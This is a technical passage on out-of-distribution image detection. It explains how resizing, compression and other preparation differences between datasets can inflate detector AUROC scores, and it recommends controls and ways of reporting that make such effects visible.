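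Barkley and colleagues avoided this mismatch in their May 2026 experiments. Following DiffPath's protocol, they shrank the CelebA portraits to 32×32 before enlarging all the small-dataset images to the encoder's input size. They then normalised the images with ImageNet's constants and tested two detectors on the features of frozen encoders. One is a version of Mahalanobis that needs no class labels. It computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features z of all ID training images and scores a new image by

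score(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The table gives its AUROC with three sizes of DINOv3, a recent self-supervised encoder. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and SSB-hard is the harder part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

| ID set | OOD set | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
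| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |

Barkley and colleagues' other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and measures how the estimated density changes around each image. With the small encoder, its average on the two ImageNet-200 tests was 9.3 points below that of Mahalanobis, but the gap shrank to 0.5 points with the large one. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve.

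The CIFAR-100 result is the best evidence that larger encoders also detect more of the content, because a difference in preparation between the two sets can hardly explain the rise from 86.4% to 97.0%. The ImageNet-200 tests support this less directly. They avoid the sevenfold enlargement by using ordinary photographs for both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets, but those photographs may still differ in compression or earlier resizing.

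Mahalanobis reached 100% on CelebA after the same reduction that had lowered DiffPath's AUROC to 50.2%. A strong encoder can therefore tell portraits from CIFAR's animals and vehicles without the difference in sharpness, though other traces of shrinking may still help. But Barkley and colleagues report no results without the reduction, and a mismatch could not have raised a score of 100%, so their results cannot show how much the step mattered.

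Self-supervised encoders are also a favourable choice for this test, because Ramos and colleagues found the weakest traces of processing history in them. However, they tested earlier DINO models rather than DINOv3. A detector built on CLIP might depend more on how the portraits were prepared.

Mahalanobis could also amplify a weak trace. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to features that vary little among the ID images, and a feature that responds to blur may vary very little if all those images were enlarged in the same way. Suppose one feature describes content and has a standard deviation of 1, while another describes sharpness and has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two are uncorrelated, an OOD image that differs from the mean by 1 in content and 0.5 in sharpness gets a score of

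1²/1² + 0.5²/0.05² = 1 + 100 = 101

Nearly all of this score comes from sharpness, although in the original units the two sets differ twice as much in content as in sharpness. A detector may therefore be able to separate the sets even when the encoder retains only a faint trace of processing.

Detectors that use diffusion models instead of pretrained encoders need the same care. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) adds noise to an image and measures the error when a diffusion model trained on ID data restores it. It combines this error with a measure of how strongly the model's internal features react to small changes in the image. The paper proves that the restoration error can be lower for OOD images than for ID images if the OOD images are easy enough to denoise.

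An enlarged image contains little fine detail, which probably makes it easier to denoise. With sharp portraits as ID data and enlarged CIFAR images as OOD data, the blur could therefore lower the AUROC of the restoration error instead of raising it. Anyone comparing *DUO*'s scores with those of Barkley and colleagues should first check that both prepared the portraits the same way.

### Compression in tests of AI-generated images

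Researchers who build detectors of AI-generated images have documented the same kind of mismatch more thoroughly. Their datasets often store real photographs as JPEG files and generated images as PNG files, which do not discard detail, so a detector can tell real images from generated ones by their compression.

*BIAS-ID* shows how easily this happens with a pretrained encoder. It trained a single layer on top of a frozen CLIP encoder to distinguish photographs from matching generated images, and repeated the training with different compression. Each resulting detector estimates the probability that an image is generated. The table shows how much compressing the test images at a range of quality levels changed that probability on average.

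| Compression during training | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random quality for both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only generated images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

In the second row, compression makes both kinds of image look real to the detector, and in the third it makes both look generated. *BIAS-ID* distinguishes this bias from a lack of robustness. A biased detector's scores move in the same direction for both classes. If compression only makes images harder to classify, the detector becomes less certain about both classes, so the scores of real images rise, those of generated images fall, and the two changes roughly cancel.

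To measure this, the researchers added the average changes for the two classes at each quality level, took the absolute value and averaged it over the levels. The result can range from 0 to 2. For JPEG compression, five of the six published detectors tested on one pair of datasets had values between 0.08 and 0.28, while the sixth, AIDE, had 1.07. AIDE's AUROC improved on average when the images were compressed, so AUROC alone would not have revealed the bias.

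Resizing also changed the scores of UnivFD, a published detector that puts a single layer on top of CLIP. Doubling image size with bicubic interpolation raised its average score from 0.07 to 0.16 on real images and from 0.34 to 0.50 on generated ones. Halving image size with bilinear interpolation lowered the averages to 0.03 and 0.13. CLIP's features evidently changed with image size, though part of the change may reflect lost detail or a different view of the scene after cropping.

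### Re-encoding both classes

Giving both classes the same compression shows how much a mismatch contributed to the results. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, did this with 800 real JPEG photographs and 700 generated PNG images. They tested detectors that use pretrained networks without training on generated images.

One of these detectors passes an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and measures how much the image changes. When the researchers used AlexNet to measure the change, compressing all images at JPEG quality 50 raised the detector's AUROC from 74.0% to 76.2%. This gain was suspicious because compression discards information. When they first saved every image at quality 95, the same compression raised the AUROC only from 74.9% to 76.0%. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from one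 generator, BigGAN, whose images had been enlarged from a low resolution.

Using a shared format halved the apparent benefit but changed the detectors' AUROCs on otherwise uncompressed images by at most one point. The mismatch had therefore affected the conclusion about compression more than the overall scores. The correction was incomplete because the real photographs had now been compressed twice and the generated images only once.

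The simplest of Zhou and Wang's detectors is the closest to an OOD detector. It compares each image's features from DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, with those of the nearest real photographs and flags distant images as generated. Its AUROC was 56.8% with the original formats and 56.7% after re-encoding, so it made almost no use of the difference between JPEG and PNG. This agrees with the weak traces that Ramos and colleagues found in self-supervised encoders. However, Zhou and Wang resized every image before computing these features, which may have removed much of the compression noise.

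Resizing had a much larger effect than file format on the autoencoder detector. With VGG-16 instead of AlexNet as the measure of change, resizing the shorter side to 512 pixels raised the detector's AUROC on BigGAN images from 52.8% to 91.1%, but lowered it on Midjourney images from 98.9% to 83.4%. Each figure comes from only 100 generated images, but the differences are too large to attribute to the sample alone.

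### A mismatch within one file format

Real and generated images can share a file type and size but still have been processed differently. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces, all 1024×1024 JPEG files. JPEG compression represents each block of 8×8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. A quantisation table in the file's header records how much rounding was applied, with larger numbers meaning stronger compression.

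In a sample of 250 images from each class, all the real faces shared one quantisation table, whose entries summed to 1,483, and all the generated faces shared another, whose entries summed to 375. A program could therefore separate these images perfectly by reading only their file headers. The detectors receive only pixels, but the rounding set by these tables changes the pixels too.

The best detector had an AUROC of 99.6% on the faces and 45.6% on a separate set of 80 screenshots, with a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 59%. Singh and colleagues could not tell whether it failed on the screenshots because it had lost a compression cue or because they showed different subjects and came from other generators. They had not re-encoded the faces identically and scored them again. The detector's training may also explain its high score on the faces, since its developers had used images from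 a similar type of generator.

### How far this applies to OOD detection

These experiments show that pretrained encoders can retain traces of processing and that a simple classifier can learn to use them. They do not show how much these traces raise AUROC in an OOD benchmark, because researchers fit the detectors differently in the two tasks.

Detectors of generated images usually learn from examples of both classes, so if compression separates the classes, training directly rewards the detector for using it. Most OOD detectors are fitted only to ID images, so their training provides no such reward. They respond to a trace only if it moves an image's score outside the usual ID range, as in the examples with KNN and Mahalanobis. A detector tuned on OOD validation images, such as MDSEns, could learn the trace more directly.

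Generated images also differ less in content from the real photographs in the same test, because they are meant to imitate photographs. A faint compression artefact can then be one of the clearest differences between the two. Portraits and trucks differ in many other ways, so the same artefact would probably add little to an AUROC that is already close to 100%.

Processing traces are therefore likely to matter most when the OOD images resemble the ID images in content but come from another source. This is the case when ImageNet is tested against new photographs of similar objects, and large encoders still have room to improve on these tests. If the sources differ in compression, a better score could come from recognising content more accurately or from greater sensitivity to compression artefacts.

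## How to report shift so that the effect of preparation is visible

Processing traces can raise a detector's score even when they have nothing to do with what the images show, and readers cannot check for this from a single AUROC. A tester can also report anything from a few lines describing the processing to control experiments that need new image files.

### Describing the preparation

The easiest step is to describe the preparation in enough detail for someone else to rebuild the test images. The table gives an example for an invented test of a CIFAR-10 network on LSUN.

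| Item | CIFAR-10 (ID) | LSUN (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Images used | All 10,000 test images | All 10,000 test images |
| Source size | 32×32 | 256 pixels on the shorter side |
| File format | Pixel values, no lossy compression | JPEG, quality 75 |
| Earlier processing | Shrunk from larger web pictures, filter unknown | Resized once by the makers of the dataset |
| Library and version | No resize | Pillow 11.0 |
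| Filter | No resize | Bicubic |
| Anti-aliasing | No resize | Yes, automatic in Pillow |
| Crop | None | Central 32×32 pixels |
| Order of steps | Scale to 0–1, normalise | Resize, crop, save as PNG, scale to 0–1, normalise |
| Constants (red channel) | Mean 0.491, standard deviation 0.202 | The same |
| Prepared files | Checksum | Checksum |

Recent papers often give only part of this information. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) states that it shrinks the higher-resolution dataset in each comparison, and cites the DiffPath result as its reason. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists its image sizes and normalisation constants but not its resizing filter, and refers readers to its code for the remaining details. It normalises CIFAR-10 with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 instead of the constants in the table, so the phrase "normalised CIFAR-10" doesn't tell readers which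 constants were used.

The order of resizing and cropping matters when the crop has a fixed size. Bergamin and colleagues resized the 218×178-pixel CelebA portraits and then cropped the centre to get 32×32 images. Cropping the central 140×140 pixels first and then shrinking them to 32×32 would make the face about 27% larger than shrinking the full width to 32 pixels.

The pixel dimensions of downloaded images are worth checking. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) found that every image in ODIN's cropped LSUN and TinyImageNet files has a black frame two pixels wide, so the images measure 36×36 pixels instead of 32×32. The paper takes this to be a mistake. The frame covers 272 of the 1,296 pixels, or 21% of the image. A central 32×32 crop removes it, but resizing the whole image to 32×32 keeps most of it. A tester who did either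 could truthfully report using ODIN's cropped LSUN set. The paper's own detector scored about the same with and without the frame, whereas ODIN and Mahalanobis were more sensitive to it.

The description should also identify the exact network. Szyc and colleagues compared three public implementations of ResNet with about 100 layers, all between 92.9% and 94.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. A detector that uses the highest raw class score had an AUROC of 89.0% on SVHN with one implementation and 70.1% with another.

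A full description of how the images were prepared makes a test repeatable but doesn't show how much the preparation affected the score. It also cannot recover missing details, such as the code used to shrink ODIN's LSUN photographs.

### A simple statistic beside each score

A tester can get a first estimate of the effect of preparation by reporting the AUROC of a simple pixel statistic next to the detector's. For example, total variation, which measures differences between neighbouring pixels, separated ODIN's shrunken LSUN set from CIFAR-10 better than a classifier's top probability did. A reader who saw both figures would not take the classifier's AUROC as good evidence that the classifier had recognised new content.

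The calculation takes minutes and needs no trained network, so a tester can try several statistics. Average brightness, contrast and the share of pure black pixels along the border would each reveal a different fault. A tester can also compute entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. Wang and colleagues suggest it as a check on a test set's complexity, which they use to explain why some sets are harder to detect than others.

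Testers must compute the statistic on the images that enter the network. A plain mid-grey patch of 32×32 pixels, each with a value of 0.5, has a total variation of 0. Adding a black frame around it creates 4 × 32 = 128 places where grey meets black, which raises total variation to 128 × 0.5² = 32 per colour channel. If a tester computes total variation on the framed files but gives the network a central crop that removes the frame, the measured difference is absent from the detector's input.

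A high AUROC for the statistic does not prove that the preparation is at fault, because some subjects are naturally smooth or rough. It also does not prove that the detector uses the same difference. To check, the tester can score only the OOD images whose total variation falls within the middle 90% of ID values. If the detector's AUROC drops from 95% to 75% on this subset, it may depend on roughness or something related to it. But the subset may also contain different scenes. For example, bedrooms with patterned wallpaper might remain while those with plain walls drop out, so a controlled test is still needed to find the cause.

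### Ranges over filters and intervals over training runs

A tester can prepare the OOD set with several resizing filters and report the lowest and highest scores. In the Pillow tests in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, Gram on CIFAR-10 scores 90.6–91.3% with the three smoothed filters and 99.2% with nearest-neighbour.

The range depends on which filters the tester includes. Bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos with smoothing are reasonable defaults, along with any filter the intended application uses. Nearest-neighbour is a useful check for sensitivity to aliasing, but it should have its own column. If the tester included it in the range, a reader could not tell whether 90.6–99.2% reflected ordinary variation or one faulty resize.

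Some detectors also depend on the filter used in training. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) generated artificial outliers and resized them before training on them. It tried bilinear interpolation, nearest-neighbour and a random mixture of the two during training, while keeping the test images as an earlier protocol prescribed. Performance seemed to drop sharply when the training and test filters differed. For a method of this kind, the tester should report both filters, because a range of results across test filters alone could reflect how well each one matches the training filter.

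Variation between training runs needs a separate figure. Szyc and colleagues recommend training the network several times and giving a confidence interval. With n runs, a mean m and a standard deviation s, the usual 95% interval is

m ± t · s/√n

where t is about 2.26 for ten runs and 2.78 for five. In their ten runs on SVHN, the interval is about ±0.8 points for top probability and ±11 for KNN. A six-point gain for KNN from one run would therefore mean little.

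Scoring a network with an extra filter takes much less compute than retraining it. With five networks and three filters, the tester trains five times and runs 15 scoring passes. To compare two filters, the tester can subtract one score from the other for each network and compute the interval from the five differences. This removes much of the variation that affects both scores.

Szyc and colleagues acknowledge that retraining large models is often too expensive. A tester can still resample the test images, as *BIAS-ID* does 10,000 times for its confidence intervals, but this measures uncertainty from the choice of images and not from training. In Szyc and colleagues' tests, the choice of OOD images mattered far less than the training seed, so a narrow interval can make a result look more certain than it is.

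### The processing control

The range of results across filters shows that preparation matters, but not whether the detector would flag familiar images prepared in the same way. A processing control tests this by extending the earlier check of splitting the ID photographs in half. The tester gives one half the same processing as the OOD images and measures how well the detector separates it from the other half. For a network trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10, the tester would shrink one half of the held-out photographs to 32×32, then enlarge them with the same code that enlarges the CIFAR images.

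The tester should also report how many of the processed ID images the detector rejects at its normal threshold, because this rate is easier to relate to an application than the AUROC. Suppose ID scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and processing raises every score by 1. The AUROC between untouched and processed images is then 76%, and a threshold that rejects 5% of the untouched images rejects 26% of the processed ones.

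If each image is available in both forms, the tester can also subtract the image's original score from its new one. *BIAS-ID* calls this difference the score shift and notes that effects common to both copies cancel. The score shift can reveal changes too small to affect the AUROC much. If every score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, the AUROC is only 53%, but the rise appears in every pair.

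The control is harder to run on CIFAR-10 against LSUN, because the CIFAR images are already small. Enlarging them to 256×256 and shrinking them with the suspect code can miss the fault completely, because the enlarged images contain no fine detail to turn into aliasing. After a bilinear enlargement, nearest-neighbour shrinking picks pixels that, along each row, are 15/16 of an original pixel and 1/16 of its neighbour, so the result is almost the original image. The AUROC would stay near 50% even if the same code had filled the LSUN photographs with jagged detail.

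The tester therefore needs familiar photographs at a higher resolution, such as the 96×96 images in STL-10. These come from a different source than CIFAR-10, so both halves of the control should be STL-10 images, one half shrunk with smoothing and the other with the suspect code. The STL-10 images are shrunk by a factor of three and the LSUN photographs by a factor of eight, so the control only approximates what happened to the LSUN photographs. If nobody knows which code was used, the tester can try several likely filters.

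### Content and processing in one table

The control measures how processing affects familiar content, but processing may affect new content differently. Aliasing, for example, probably changes a bedroom with striped curtains more than an aeroplane against a clear sky. A two-by-two table covers both cases. Each cell gives the AUROC between one group of images and a separate set of untouched ID images.

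The values below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that new content and altered processing each raise the mean score by 1. If two mean scores differ by d, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2).

| Content | Original processing | Altered processing |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| OOD | 76.0% | 92.1% |

An ordinary benchmark with mismatched preparation gives only the 92.1% figure. The top right cell is the processing control, and the bottom left cell measures new content without the altered processing. Comparing the two groups in the right-hand column gives the result with matched processing, which is also 76.0% here.

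Content and processing each add 26.0 points above chance on their own, but together they add 42.1 rather than 52.0, so any division of the total between them depends on which one the tester changes first. Processing appears to account for 26.0 points, or 62% of the total, if the tester changes it first, but only 16.1 points, or 38%, if the tester changes content first. Neither share is right, because the two effects are equal in this example.

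The mismatch arises because AUROC cannot exceed 100%. If each effect raised scores by 2 instead of 1, each alone would give an AUROC of 92.1%, and adding the gains would predict 134% for both. Average scores would add up correctly in this example, but only because the example assumes that the two effects are independent. In a real network, blur might hide the details that make an object look unfamiliar. The tester should therefore report all four cells without splitting the total shift between the two effects.

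The same caution applies to the SCOOD benchmark, because Yang and colleagues changed the interpolation rule before re-sorting the images by content. The measured effect of each change might have been different if they had re-sorted first.

The two-by-two table is a suggestion rather than an established standard, but some published designs come close to it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* crosses eight levels of content shift with eight levels of appearance shift, but does not isolate processing. *BIAS-ID* compresses real and generated images separately and reports accuracy for every combination of quality levels. An ordinary robustness test covers only the diagonal of that grid, where real and generated images have the same quality. Two detectors in *BIAS-ID*, trained with opposite compression biases, give very similar results on the diagonal and differ clearly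 only where the two kinds of image have different quality.

A full table requires the original files for both sets of images, so it is practical for new benchmarks and for old ones whose makers kept the originals, but not for archives that contain only finished 32×32 images.

### Measuring the distance between datasets

Another approach is to measure the distance between the two datasets without the detector, which avoids mistaking a weak detector for a small shift.

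One method trains a classifier to tell the datasets apart. The tester labels the images by source, trains on part of each set and measures accuracy on the rest. If the sources are identical, accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 held-out images from each set, chance alone would rarely take it above about 52%. A higher accuracy a also gives a minimum for the distance:

D ≥ 2a − 1

D is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same group of images. It ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never overlap. An accuracy of 95% means that D is at least 0.90, allowing for sampling error. An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence about D, because another classifier might have found a difference.

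A kernel two-sample test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance that Liang and colleagues computed. To check whether chance could explain the MMD, the tester pools the images, randomly splits them into two new groups and recomputes the MMD, repeating this, for example, 999 times. If the original MMD exceeds all 999 recomputed values, the p-value is 1/1,000. A small p-value is evidence that the sets differ, but it is a poor measure of how much, since even a trivial difference becomes detectable with enough images. The test needs no training, but with 10,000 images per set it compares about 200 million pairs.

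Both methods use the prepared images, so the same artefacts affect them. The classifier may be affected more than an OOD detector, because it is trained to use any difference between the sources. ODIN's black frame alone would be enough for perfect accuracy. An MMD computed on pixels also changes with preparation, as it did between shrunken and cropped LSUN photographs. Using features from a pretrained encoder may reduce the problem, but those features can also retain traces of processing.

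A distance between ID and OOD images is more useful when reported with a control, which is the same distance computed between untouched ID images and ID images with altered processing. If a classifier separates ID from OOD images with 97% accuracy, and the two versions of the ID images with 96%, the 97% is poor evidence that the ID and OOD images differ in content.

### Different shifts behind similar scores

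Even with matched preparation, a single score can't identify the kind of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that very different sets of images can have the same distribution of scores. The proof divides all images with a given score into two groups, then makes one group rarer and the other more common while keeping the total number with that score the same. Repeating this for other scores produces a new dataset that a detector using only the score cannot distinguish from the original.

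Heng and colleagues tested a version of DiffPath that reduces each image to one number and another that uses six. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from their negatives, in which dark and light are swapped, the one-number version had an AUROC of 50.0% and the six-number version had 99.4%.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* also measured how much information ordinary detectors retain about the kind of shift. It used CIFAR-10 as ID data and five kinds of OOD image: mirrored photographs, photographs partly covered in black, photographs altered slightly to mislead a classifier, butterflies and handwritten digits. The researchers trained a small network to identify the kind of shift from the detector's score alone. Guessing among five equally common kinds would be right 20% of the time.

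| Detector | Average AUROC | Kind of shift identified |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 73.2% | 32.1% |
| Top probability | 82.6% | 37.6% |
| Energy | 81.9% | 43.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 49.6% |
| Ten scores combined | Not reported | 70.8% |
| DISC | 82.6% | 71.3% |

DISC, the method the paper proposes, adds noise to an image, restores it with a diffusion model and compares the noisy and restored versions. It does this at several noise levels and measures differences in pixels, structure and texture. It has the same AUROC as top probability, but it identifies the kind of shift almost twice as often.

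Combining ten ordinary detector scores worked nearly as well as DISC on CIFAR-10, so testers could get much of the benefit by keeping several scores for each image. With ImageNet as ID data, the combined scores identified only 33.7% of shifts, compared with 62.0% for DISC. Both approaches need labelled examples of each kind of shift to reach these figures, and a deployed system may not have them.

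Some of the shifts may also be recognisable from how the images were prepared. The researchers copied the grey digits into three identical colour channels and resized them, so a program could identify them by checking whether the channels match. Adding a sixth kind of shift, made up of familiar photographs resized with a different filter, would show whether DISC can tell a resizing artefact from a new object.

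### Choosing a report to fit the question

What to report depends on the purpose of the test. The table shows what to include in addition to a full description of the preparation and, where retraining is feasible, intervals over training runs.

| Question | Preparation | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| How will the detector behave in use? | Collect familiar and new content in the forms users will submit, then apply the application's own pipeline to all of it | AUROC and FPR95 with that pipeline; share of familiar images rejected, by camera or source |
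| Does the detector recognise new content? | Take both sets from one source, or match their processing from originals of similar size; remove familiar objects from the OOD set | AUROC with matched processing, as a range over smoothed filters; processing control; simple statistic; results for each new class |
| How robust is the system to changes in image quality? | Use familiar images in untouched and altered copies, plus photographs from other cameras or scanners where available | Classifier accuracy before and after the change; AUROC between the two versions; correctly labelled images rejected and wrongly labelled images accepted |
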